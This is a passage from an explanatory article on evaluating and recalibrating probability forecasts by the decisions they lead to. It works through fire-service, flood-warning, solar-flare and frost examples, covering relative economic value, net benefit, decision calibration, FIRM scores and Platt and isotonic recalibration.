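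They then suppose that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and look for the threshold with the lowest cost. If correct warnings cost nothing, calibrated probabilities would imply a threshold of 1/21, or just under 5%. They find a threshold of 24%.

An ECE of 0.016 is less impressive than it sounds, because only 104 of the 71,729 windows of data in the test set were followed by such a flare. A forecaster who said 0% every time would miss every flare, yet have an ECE of about 0.0015, less than a tenth of the model's, and a slightly better Brier score (0.0015 against 0.002). Both scores mostly reflect small errors on tens of thousands of quiet windows. At a threshold of 24%, the model flagged all 104 windows that preceded a flare, with 115 false alarms, which is very good.

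The limited range of the main threshold search can't explain why the chosen threshold was so high. The search tried only values from 10% to 90%, so it could not have chosen 5%. But the model's forecast was at least 24% before every flare in the test, so a threshold below 10% could only have added false alarms.

The small number of flares is a more plausible explanation. Because a miss costs so much, the threshold with the lowest total cost is the highest one that still catches every flare, so it depends on the flare window with the lowest forecast. Changing one window could have changed the threshold considerably. The 104 windows may also represent few separate events. Measurements arrive every 12 minutes, so if a window starts at each one, 104 consecutive windows would start within 21 hours and could all precede a single flare.

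Chance probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the forecasts also seem too high around the threshold. The model gave a probability between 24% and 46% on 82 occasions. If those forecasts were calibrated, we would expect flares on at least 20 of those occasions, but there were flares on 12, or 15%.

This overforecasting most likely comes from how Žilinskas and colleagues trained the model. The largest part of their training penalty is the focal loss, a version of the logarithmic score that gives less weight to cases the model already predicts well. It multiplies the logarithmic penalty by (1 − p)² when a flare happens and by p² when none does. This helps the model learn from rare events, but the score is no longer proper. When the true risk is 1/21, the forecast that minimises the focal loss is about 25%. A model that minimised this loss exactly would therefore need a threshold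 of 25%, close to the 24% that the search found. A forecast of 35% would correspond to a true risk of about 16%, which also fits the 12 flares in 82 windows.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because other terms also shaped the training and the exponent of 2 in the focal loss rose gradually from zero. In their tuning results, Žilinskas and colleagues list a best exponent of 3.4 for this task, which would move the figure from 25% to about 32%. Still, calibration worsened in their own experiments as the exponent rose. With final exponents of 1, 2 and 4, the ECE was 0.003, 0.008 and 0.043, compared with 0.0023 for a version trained with the ordinary logarithmic score.

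That version appeared much worse at telling flares from quiet periods. This would be strong evidence for the focal loss if the comparison were fair, but it may not be. Žilinskas and colleagues scored the forecasts by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of flares caught, using a threshold of at least 10%. For calibrated forecasts, the threshold that maximizes this score is the base rate, which is 0.15% here. A well-calibrated model could separate flares from quiet periods well and still score poorly because it rarely gives a probability as high as 10%.

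The ECE could hardly have shown any of this. Žilinskas and colleagues calculated it with 15 equal-sized bins of about 4,800 windows each, so the top bin contains all 219 windows with forecasts of 24% or more, along with more than 4,500 lower forecasts. Even in a bin of their own, the 82 windows between 24% and 46% would add less than 0.0004 to the ECE. The reliability diagram gives a better hint, with a largest gap of 0.263. That figure must come from different bins or a different training run, because the reported counts limit the gap in any equal-sized bin to 0.24.

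In this test, a satellite operator who took the ECE as proof of calibration and acted at 5% would have caught no more flares than at 24%, with at least as many false alarms. The 24% threshold is reasonable for this version of the model, but it applies only to this version. Retraining with a different exponent could change the best threshold even if the costs and the Sun's behavior stayed the same.

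The choice of threshold also affects how much warning the operator gets. Žilinskas and colleagues replayed the days before the flare of 6 September 2017, the largest of its solar cycle, which they had kept out of the training data. More than 52 hours before the flare, the forecast probability first passed 20%, but it didn't reach 46%, the threshold they had chosen using a general accuracy score, until less than three hours before.

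## Scoring forecasts by the decisions they produce

A service that knows its own costs can measure a forecast's usefulness directly instead of guessing it from the average error. It can go back through past forecasts, work out on which days it would have deployed, and add up what it would have paid. Over the county's 1,000 days, the total is $9.6 million with calibrated forecasts, $10.4 million with the high forecaster and $10.8 million with the low one.

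### Relative economic value

These totals mean little to another county, where crews may cost more or fires may be rarer. Relative economic value puts them on a common scale. Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), defines it as

V = (E_fixed − E_forecast) / (E_fixed − E_perfect).

E_forecast is the expense of following the forecast, E_perfect is the expense with perfect foresight, and E_fixed is the expense of always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. In the county, never deploying costs 15,800 and perfect foresight costs 1,580, so a forecast can save at most 14,220. A forecast's value is the share of that maximum it saves. The calibrated forecasts save 6,200, for a value of 0.44. The high forecaster saves 5,400 and the low one 5,000, for values of 0.38 and 0.35.

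A value of 0 means that the forecast saves nothing, and ECMWF advises users to return to the better fixed policy if the value is negative. That advice would apply to the county if it used the forecaster whose odds are 7.4 times too high, who has crews out every day and scores −0.30. Even the calibrated forecasts score only 0.44, because they can't show which of the days with a 15% forecast will bring a fire.

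The value also depends on which days the calculation includes. The low forecaster's value drops from 0.35 to −0.06 when only the 400 days of dry weather are counted. A supplier could advertise a respectable value by including months when nobody would have considered calling in crews.

The value changes with the cost-loss ratio, so forecasters usually plot it as a curve. The table gives a few points on the county's curves.

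| Forecaster | Value at C/L of 5% | At 10% | At 25% | Range of C/L with positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2% to 60% |
| High | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 4% to 60% |
| Low | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2% to 45% |

The curve peaks where C/L equals the base rate. Always acting and never acting cost the same there, so the base rate alone gives a user no reason to prefer either. Richardson shows that the value at this peak equals the hit rate (the share of events for which the user acted) minus the false alarm rate. For the calibrated forecasts, that is 0.85 minus 0.36, or 0.49.

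A single summary score can hide large savings for some users. In one of Richardson's examples, the forecasts predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 20 mm of rain would fall, which happened about 2% of the time. The Brier skill score, which reflects the combined savings of users with every possible cost-loss ratio, was only 0.06. Yet users with a ratio near 2% could have saved about 60% as much as they would have with perfect forecasts.

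The width of the curve shows how many kinds of user a forecast can help. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together give probabilities. For unusually high or low values one day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble from 0.01 to 0.89. The county's ratio of 0.10 falls within both ranges, but a flood authority with a ratio of 0.03 would benefit only from the ensemble.

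### Value at the best threshold

Published values often assume that users know how to correct the forecast. For example, *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold on the test data and reports the highest value for each cost-loss ratio. Richardson plots value against cost-loss ratio in the same way.

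By that method, all three of the county's forecasters score 0.44. The high forecaster does best with a threshold of 20% and the low one with a threshold of 5%, and both then send crews on the right 200 days. But a chief who uses the 10% threshold implied by the costs gets only 0.38 or 0.35 from their forecasts. The highest value is what the forecasts could be worth after correction, and the value at C/L is what they are worth now. A supplier should report both, since the difference is the loss from miscalibration at that ratio. When events are rare, the highest value will also be somewhat inflated, because chance affects which threshold scores best.

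A forecaster can also score well at one cost ratio despite errors that would matter at another. The large-error forecaster, who says 60% when the risk is 30%, scores 0.44 at the county's ratio, the same as the calibrated one. If crews cost $80,000 a day, the threshold would be 40%, and the county would deploy needlessly on the days when this forecaster says 60%. The large-error forecaster would then score 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the calibrated one. A service that expects its costs to change should look at the curve on both sides of its present ratio.

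### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, the measure from the medical studies, rests on the same threshold. At the risk t where a doctor can't decide whether to treat, the expected benefit of treating, tB, equals the expected harm, (1 − t)H. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore t/(1 − t), which is the weight that net benefit gives to needless treatments:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

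where TP and FP are the numbers of justified and needless treatments among n patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to a formula by the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who subtracted the losses from false positives from the profits on true ones.

The table shows the county's net benefits at its 10% threshold.

| Policy | Justified deployments | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 days | Saving over never deploying |
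|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts | 51 | 149 | 34.4 | 6,200 |
| High forecaster | 67 | 333 | 30.0 | 5,400 |
| Low forecaster | 33 | 47 | 27.8 | 5,000 |
| Always deploy | 79 | 921 | −23.3 | −4,200 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the net benefits by the 79 severe fires gives 0.44, 0.38 and 0.35, the same figures as the relative economic values. The two measures differ when the threshold is below the base rate, because relative economic value then compares the forecast with always acting. They still rank forecasts in the same order at any one threshold.

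A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) write in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that many readers still misunderstand the method, which was introduced in 2006. They suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", because the threshold reflects how much someone minds a needless treatment compared with a missed disease. For a fire service, the horizontal axis would show how the chief weighs false alarms against missed fires, and the chief would choose the forecaster with the highest curve over the plausible range of thresholds.

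Differences in net benefit can't be compared across thresholds because a unit of net benefit is worth a different amount of money at each one. If crews cost $50,000 a day instead of $20,000, each justified deployment is worth $150,000 instead of $180,000. Millard and Flach suggest adding their perfect-calibration curve to this plot too. At a threshold of 10%, the county's curve would be 4.4 units above the high forecaster's and 6.7 units above the low forecaster's.

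Net benefit and relative economic value are correct only if the data contain the right proportion of days without events. Suppose a clerk enters all 79 severe fire days into a database but only one in three of the quiet days. The high forecaster then appears to have 111 false alarms and a net benefit of 54.7, and wrongly ranks above the calibrated one, which appears to have about 50 false alarms and a net benefit of 45.5. Counting each sampled quiet day three times corrects the ranking. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same case for weighting in medical studies that compare patients who fell ill with only a sample of those who didn't.

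### What a forecast leads a service to expect

A chief usually has to ask for a budget before the season begins, and can estimate it from the forecasts. With calibrated forecasts, the county's expected and actual costs are both 9,600. With the low forecaster's figures, the county deploys on 80 days, at a cost of 1,600, and expects 23.6 severe fires on the other days, at a cost of 4,720, for an expected total of 6,320. But 46 severe fires occur on the days without extra crews, and the county pays 10,800. The cost gap is the difference between expected and actual cost, here 4,480.

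Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, made this comparison the basis of a new definition of calibration. Let ℓ be the loss for each combination of outcome and action, and let δ be a rule that turns a forecast p into an action. A forecast is decision-calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for all of them,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))],

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. The left side is the cost a user would calculate in advance, and the right side is the cost that follows.

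Decision calibration provides two guarantees to users whose loss functions belong to the set. They can estimate their losses accurately in advance, and they can't reduce those losses by using a rule designed for another user in the set. The second guarantee follows from the first. Each user picks the rule with the lowest loss according to the forecast, and if the forecast gives the true loss of every rule, the rule they pick has the lowest true loss.

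That argument requires accurate costs for both the rule the user follows and the rules they reject. The cost gap usually covers only the rule the user follows, so it can be zero even when the forecasts lead to expensive decisions.

| Forecaster | Expected cost | Actual cost | Cost gap | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 | 0.44 |
| High | 12,800 | 10,400 | 2,400 | 0.38 |
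| Low | 6,320 | 10,800 | 4,480 | 0.35 |
| Small-error | 10,400 | 10,400 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Large-error | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 7.9% every day | 15,800 | 15,800 | 0 | 0 |

On the 200 days when the small-error forecaster gives a probability of 12% instead of 8%, the county deploys and pays the $20,000 a day it expected to pay, so the gap between expected and actual cost is zero. It still spends $800,000 more than necessary over those days. The error appears only in the estimated cost of keeping the crews at home on those days. The forecasts imply that this would raise the total cost to $11.2 million, when it would actually lower it to $9.6 million.

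Zhao and colleagues show that their condition is equivalent to a simpler check. For each action, the average forecast on the occasions when a user takes it should match the frequency of the event on those occasions. On the 400 days when the small-error forecaster brings in the crews, the forecast probabilities add up to 75 severe fires, but only 67 occur. In a real record, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. For forecasts of a single event that either happens or doesn't, passing this check at every possible threshold is the same as ordinary calibration.

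Decision calibration is more useful when there are many possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a neural network that assigns probabilities to seven kinds of skin lesion. Checking every combination of seven probabilities would take far too much data, but a hospital that only has to decide whether to treat needs less detail. With an invented table of losses, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the network's probabilities implied, but the two nearly matched after correction. The correction also reduced the actual loss, averaged over 500 randomly generated loss tables, but only slightly. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that achieving decision calibration can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many classes, even with enough data.

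Chance also affects the cost gap. Over 1,000 independent days, the number of missed fires would vary enough to give even the county's calibrated forecaster a typical gap of about 820, well below the low forecaster's 4,480. The county can calculate the gap from its own accounts even if its crews prevent fires, because a deployment costs the same whether or not a fire would have come. But to find out what another policy would have cost, the county also has to estimate how many fires the crews prevented.

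### Threshold calibration

The standard calibration check for forecasts of amounts, such as rainfall or river height, pools all days. A forecast that is too low on dangerous days can therefore pass if it is too high on quiet ones. A flood service that deploys when the forecast chance of a river rising above 4 metres is at least 10% would then misjudge its costs on both kinds of day.

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, require the forecast to pass the check separately on the days when the service deploys and the days when it doesn't. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the river will reach y or less. For every height y₀, every probability α and every level c between 0 and 1, they require

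P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α) = c.

The flood service deploys when F(4) is at most 0.9, so its deployment days are one of the groups the condition covers. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the cost gap, which they call the reliability gap, is zero for every decision of this type, at all costs and thresholds.

They tested the idea with invented costs on two problems. In one, a hospital decides whether to schedule a new patient based on a forecast of how long a current patient will stay, using records of 26,089 intensive care stays. In the other, an agency sends aid to places where satellite images suggest that wealth is below a set level. Adjusting the forecasts to meet the condition reduced the gap more than other kinds of calibration did, and decisions cost about the same or less.

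Sahoo and colleagues warn that accurate cost estimates don't guarantee good decisions. A forecaster who gives the same long-run distribution of river heights every day is threshold-calibrated, so the flood service could budget accurately for a year of floods without being able to predict when any of them will happen. The cost gap should always appear next to the actual cost.

### A physical and a machine-learning forecast compared

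*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) applied these ideas to two weather ensembles over Europe: ECMWF's physical model and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each produced 50 forecasts at a time for dates in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. For temperature, the two scored nearly the same on standard measures of the full forecast distribution at the lead times where the costs of decisions based on them differed most.

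Raeth and Ludwig searched for published cost functions for weather decisions and found none, so they invented some. In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect plants that die at a critical temperature, which they varied from −4°C to 4°C. Damage falls steadily to zero over the 3°C above that. Failing to protect plants that die costs 10r, protecting plants needlessly costs 10(1 − r), and protecting plants that would have died costs nothing, where r is a number between 0 and 1. The heat task has the same structure, with critical temperatures from 30°C to 38°C. In the wind task, a power company commits to a future level of output and pays a penalty if it falls short.

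| Task | Cost gap of the machine-learning model, compared with the physical one | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | From 19% smaller to 15% larger | From 15% lower to 11% higher |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | Up to 18% smaller at high temperatures | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind | Small differences in both directions | Slightly lower |

For frost, the machine-learning model did better for hardy plants and worse for sensitive ones. Growers of hardy plants would therefore need a different forecast from growers of sensitive ones, but neither group could choose between the forecasts using the standard scores. For heat, the model did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that the differences were small for wind because setting an output level draws on the whole range of wind speeds, much as general scores do.

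Actual costs are better evidence than cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel. But this also penalises good forecasts. On a day with a 2% risk and no extra crews, the county expects a cost of $4,000 and then pays either nothing or $200,000, so even a perfect probability leaves a gap. By this measure, the county's calibrated forecaster has an average gap of about $10,600 a day. A forecaster who said 0% on the 800 quietest days and was otherwise right would have an average gap of only $5,600, despite badly understating the risk. Actual cost doesn't have this flaw because it is a proper score, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected cost than the true probabilities.

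The reversal in the frost task's actual costs is therefore the most important result, but it has limits. The percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of costs and temperatures, and they come from a single year. Raeth and Ludwig also judged the physical model against ECMWF's own analysis, but the machine-learning model against the reconstruction of past weather it was trained on. A small difference between those two records on cold nights could change which forecasts appear to miss a frost.

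They doubt that a general bias explains the results, because overall checks found none at the longest lead times and the differences remained when both kinds of error cost the same. But overall checks can miss a model that is too warm on cold nights and too cold on mild ones. Such a model would need correcting at low temperatures, which could change its ranking.

*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* also finds that the choice between physical and machine-learning forecasts depends on costs. It extends relative economic value to losses that build up over successive events and to users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. In some southern European cities, ECMWF's physical model was better when protection was cheap compared with the potential loss, because it caught more events, but ECMWF's machine-learning model raised fewer false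 alarms and was therefore better when protection cost more.

### Scoring graded warnings

Many services issue warnings at several levels, such as yellow, orange and red, and judge them by measures that can encourage bad decisions. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70% of fire weather events in each region, with a false alarm ratio of no more than 40%. Taggart and colleagues point out that if forecasters have caught plenty of events by late in the year but raised too many false alarms, their best way to meet the target is to warn only when an event is almost certain. The county couldn't meet this target, because to keep its false alarm ratio at 40% it would have to deploy only on the 60% days, and it would then catch only 23% of severe fires.

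Other common measures imply a deployment threshold unrelated to costs. The critical success index divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. A chief trying to maximise it would deploy only when the forecast reached 30%, and would pay 1,200 more than necessary. Maximising the hit rate minus the false alarm rate would mean deploying whenever the risk was above the base rate, which would bring in the crews on the 8% days too, at an extra cost of 800.

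As an alternative, Taggart and colleagues offer the fixed-risk multicategory (FIRM) score, which they used to compare rain forecasts in New South Wales. The service chooses a number α between 0 and 1. The penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by warning when the probability is above 1 − α. For the county, α is 0.9, which makes a miss count as much as nine false alarms. With several warning levels, the score weights the penalty for each level the forecaster got wrong by that level's importance, then adds up the weighted penalties.

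Choosing α means deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and services may not choose what outsiders expect. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) applies the FIRM score to Australia's heatwave warnings. The Bureau had specified equal penalties for misses and false alarms, which means warning only when a heatwave is more likely than not. A health department that thought a missed heatwave was three times as bad as a false alarm would want warnings once the probability reached 25%.

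#### A flood warning with three thresholds

The FIRM score uses the same probability threshold for every warning level, but a town may want to be warned of a disaster at a lower probability than it would for a nuisance. Some weather services handle this with a risk matrix, a grid that sets the warning level according to how severe and how likely an event is. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) shows that such a grid can give a lower warning for a greater danger. If any probability below 10% counts as "unlikely" and triggers no warning, a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet an 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, produces a yellow warning. The paper prevents this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

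An invented river town illustrates the scoring. The river floods a causeway above 3 metres, closes the primary school above 4 metres, and cuts off a third of the town above 6 metres. Residents say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm at each height, and this ratio determines the probability threshold for issuing a warning. For red warnings, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* derives the same threshold for an invasive procedure when missing a cancer is four times as harmful as operating needlessly.

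| Warning | River above | Miss compared with false alarm | Threshold | Weight | Penalty for false alarm | Penalty for miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 m | Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 4 m | 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Red | 6 m | 4 times as bad | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

At each level, the false alarm penalty is the weight multiplied by the probability threshold, and the miss penalty is the weight multiplied by (1 − the threshold). Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of more than 3 metres, 30% of more than 4 metres and 15% of more than 6 metres, and the town gets an orange warning. If the river reaches 3.5 metres, the penalty is 0.75 for the needless step up from yellow to orange. If it reaches 6.5 metres, the penalty is 8 for failing to issue a red warning.

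The forecaster was still right not to issue a red warning. At a 15% risk, the expected penalty is 1.2 without a red warning (15% of 8) and 1.7 with one (85% of 2). The two penalties are equal, at 1.6, when the risk is 20%, which is therefore the threshold. The weight of 10 makes red decisions count for more in the total score, but it doesn't change the threshold because it multiplies both penalties.

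These thresholds assume that a correct warning costs nothing. If a justified evacuation costs as much as a needless one, the red threshold rises from 20% to 25%. The penalties also apply to each place separately, so when several towns need the same boats and crews, the service needs an allocation score instead.

Taggart and Wilke tested the method on a million simulated forecasts of hazardous heat. A forecaster with good information who followed the correct thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50% had an average penalty of 0.0333. With the same information, the penalty was 0.0350 for a forecaster who over-warned, using 5%, 20% and 40%, and 0.0352 for one who under-warned, using 20%, 40% and 60%. A forecaster who followed the correct thresholds but had poorer information had a penalty of 0.0984. Moderately wrong thresholds therefore added about 5% to the penalty in this simulation, while poorer information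 roughly tripled it. These relative effects would be different for a service with many days close to its thresholds, like the county's 200 days at 8%.

They also generated warnings for the rain that Tropical Cyclone Jasper brought to northeastern Australia on 17 December 2023. Early that day, a single high-resolution forecast gave 57 mm for Cairns, which called for no warning. In ECMWF's ensemble, 6 of the 51 forecasts exceeded 415 mm, the threshold for extreme rain, and the method produced an orange warning. Cairns recorded 370 mm. Farther north, between Port Douglas and Cooktown, all the forecasts mostly missed the heavy coastal rain.

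## Correcting a miscalibrated forecast

If severe fires occur on only 8% of the days when a forecaster says 12%, a fire chief can treat a 12% forecast as 8%. Recalibration makes this kind of correction for every probability the forecaster gives. It requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes but no changes to the forecaster's method, so a service can also recalibrate forecasts it buys.

### Fitting the correction

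The analyst first sets some data aside, because a model's forecasts look better on the days used to train it than they will on new days. A correction fitted to the training days would usually be too small. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) follows the usual procedure of fitting the correction to held-out data and then applying it unchanged to a separate test set. A fire service should split its record by season instead of choosing days at random, or days from the same drought will end up in both sets. It should also leave out days when extra crews may have prevented fires it would otherwise have counted.

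Platt scaling corrects the log-odds of a forecast, ln[p/(1 − p)]. It multiplies them by a number A, adds a number B and converts the result back to a probability:

p′ = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = A × ln[p/(1 − p)] + B.

The analyst chooses the A and B that give the best logarithmic score on the held-out days. Temperature scaling uses the same formula with B fixed at zero. Isotonic regression, used earlier to draw reliability diagrams, replaces each forecast with the frequency the diagram shows for it.

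The table applies all three to the county's high forecaster.

| Forecast | Days | Severe fires | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 12% | 200 | 16 | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| 22% | 120 | 18 | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| 40% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 62% | 74% |

Every method moves the 12% forecast below the 10% threshold and keeps the 22% forecast above it. The county then deploys on the right 200 days, and its total cost falls back from 10,400 to 9,600.

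When a forecaster always overestimates risk, temperature scaling does worst on the most dangerous days. It can only move all forecasts away from 50% or all of them towards it, so lowering a 12% forecast to 8% also raises a 70% forecast to 74%, even though the true risk is 60%. The method is better suited to a model whose low forecasts are too low and high forecasts are too high.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that predict which customers will leave a phone company. Temperature scaling could not correct models built from decision trees and trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models tested.

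Extra weight of this kind is common when events are rare, and it severely distorts probabilities. Suppose the county trained a model to count each severe fire day as 11.7 days, so that fire days and quiet days had equal total weight. The model would forecast about 50% when the risk is 8%, and 19% when it is 2%. A chief who took those figures literally would deploy every day. Dividing the forecast odds by 11.7 removes the distortion and requires no further fitting.

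Flores and colleagues similarly adjust for a change in the base rate by multiplying the forecast odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If severe fires rose from 7.9% of days to 15%, an 8% forecast would become 15%. The formula assumes that fire days look the same as before and are only more frequent. That may be reasonable for a disease that becomes more common, but less so for fires. If there are more fires because there are more dry, windy days, a forecast based on wind and dryness has already gone up, and adjusting it again would make it too high.

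### Choosing a method when events are rare

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) describes the basic choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling may need less data if its curve has the right shape, but it gives biased results if it doesn't. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but tends to overfit small samples.

The county's 79 severe fires are few enough for this to matter. Suppose an analyst corrects the high forecaster's forecasts using one 1,000-day record, in which fires vary by chance. Isotonic regression estimates the risk on the 200 days forecast at 12% almost entirely from those days. In about one record in eight, more than 20 of them will have severe fires, and the corrected forecast will stay above 10%. Platt scaling fits two numbers to all 1,000 days and would make that mistake in only about one record in a hundred.

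The small-error forecaster, whose only mistake is to say 12% when the risk is 8%, shows the opposite problem. Platt scaling has to fit one smooth curve to all five values, so it lowers the 12% only to 10.7%. The county would still deploy on those days and pay 10,400. With enough data, isotonic regression would correct the 12% to 8% and bring the cost back to 9,600.

Isotonic regression can also produce forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If the county had only 100 days of data, about 60 of them would have the lowest forecast, and there would be a 30% chance that none of those 60 had a severe fire. If none did, the method would correct the lowest forecast to 0%. This wouldn't affect a chief who acts when the forecast reaches 10%, but it could badly mislead a dam operator who acts at 1%.

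In a test on 15 datasets, *Beyond ECE* (2026) found that isotonic regression reduced the ECE but could leave models highly confident in wrong predictions. It rated the models' confidence as risky on 6 datasets before correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

Recalibration can also make a good model worse. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five calibration methods on 21 kinds of model. Platt scaling improved the logarithmic score only about half the time. Isotonic regression made that score slightly worse on average, although it improved the Brier score by 3.7%. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would explain the difference, because the logarithmic score penalizes them heavily when they are wrong.

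Two less familiar methods did best. Beta calibration, which extends Platt scaling with a more flexible curve, improved the logarithmic score in 67% of cases. Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the event will happen and once as if it won't, and combines the two results. It gave the largest average improvement, 14%, and produced fewer very bad results. The strongest models seldom benefited from any method, possibly in part because Manokhin and Grønhaug had to set aside some training data for calibration, which left each model with less to learn from.

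Finally, the service should therefore test the correction on days that were not used to train the model or fit the correction. It should compare the corrected and original forecasts on calibration near its threshold and on total cost, and keep the original if the correction doesn't help. Because the county has few fires, the service can leave out one season at a time, fit the correction to the others and test it on the season left out, so that every fire is used in the check.

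### What recalibration can't add

A correction that always rises with the forecast leaves the days in the same order. The high forecaster's 70% days still rank as the most dangerous and its 4% days as the safest. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes, however, that isotonic regression can disturb the ranking in small samples. If it merges the 12% and 22% days into one group, the chief can no longer tell them apart.

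Recalibration also can't distinguish between days that received the same forecast. Suppose the 120 days with a calibrated 15% forecast were 60 days with a 5% risk and 60 with a 25% risk. Deploying on the safer 60 costs 1,200 and saves only 600, but no correction can identify them, because fires occur on 15% of the 120 days, as forecast. Telling the two groups apart would require better information, such as a measure of how dry the vegetation is.

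*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides regret along these lines. It gives a formula for the part due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, and upper and lower bounds for the part due to differences in true risk among cases with the same forecast, which it calls the grouping loss. A service can estimate both parts from past data before deciding whether a better model is worth the money. For the county's high forecaster, miscalibration accounts for the entire regret of 800, so a new model would waste money unless it could also distinguish among the 15% days.

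### Frost warnings in Korea

*A plug-in energy-balance freezing module...* (Kim, Yi and Seo, November 2026) measured the value of recalibration for people deciding whether to protect crops. The study compared three models that forecast whether moisture on leaves would freeze in each of the next 12 hours at 19 Korean weather stations: a plain neural network, the same network with added equations for how leaves lose heat, and a model built from decision trees. All three were trained with extra weight on freezing hours, which gave good reason to doubt their probabilities.

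The researchers fitted isotonic regression to data from February to April 2025 and tested it on the following winter. For 25 cost-loss ratios from 0.02 to 0.50, they calculated the relative economic value for a grower who protects the crop whenever the forecast reaches that ratio. The table shows the highest value for each model without readings from leaf sensors, which many farms lack.

| Model | Highest value before | Highest value after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
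|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.575 | 0.621 | 0.1289 | 0.1126 |
| Network with leaf physics | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.1053 | 0.1040 |
| Decision trees | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.1108 | 0.1115 |

Recalibration helped the plain network most, although it hardly changed the network's discrimination. The chance that the network gave a freezing hour a higher forecast than a non-freezing one was 90.2% before recalibration and 90.1% after. Recalibration did not help the decision-tree model and made its Brier score slightly worse.

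The results also show how miscalibration can exaggerate the difference between two models. Before recalibration, the model with added physics led the plain network by 0.059. Afterwards it led by only 0.017, so a simple correction could have provided most of the apparent benefit. The remaining gap is an improvement from the physics that recalibration couldn't provide.

Kim and colleagues had to modify the correction for the network with physics. Their equations limit the probability of freezing according to the predicted leaf temperature, and isotonic regression could push a forecast above that limit. They therefore lowered any corrected forecast above the limit to the limit itself, which gave a slightly better Brier score than isotonic regression alone.

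Without leaf sensor readings, the correction left more than a third of the plain network's original reliability penalty in the new winter, compared with about a ninth when readings were available. A correction learned between February and April may not suit December, and five of the stations had no data from the earlier period. The highest value applies only to the growers who benefit most, and the study measured ice-forming conditions on leaves, not fruit damage.

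### Putting the costs into the forecast

So far, the correction has aimed for calibrated probabilities, and the costs have affected only the threshold. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* argues that the correction should account for costs too, rather than treat overstated and understated risks alike, because understating a patient's risk of cancer may delay treatment, which is usually worse than overstating it.

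The paper replaces the ECE with an expected calibration cost (ECC). Let Cᵤ be the cost of each unit of underprediction and Cₒ the cost of each unit of overprediction. For a group of cases with average forecast p and observed frequency o, the cost is

- Cₒ(p − o) if the forecast is too high
- Cᵤ(o − p) if the forecast is too low.

The ECC is the average of these costs, weighted by the number of cases in each group. In the paper's invented example, a model estimates the risk of cancer for 100 patients, and underprediction is five times as costly as overprediction.

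| Patients | Average forecast | Actual cancer rate | Contribution to ECE | Contribution to ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | 5% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 35% | 30% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 45% | 60% | 0.0150 | 0.0750 |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
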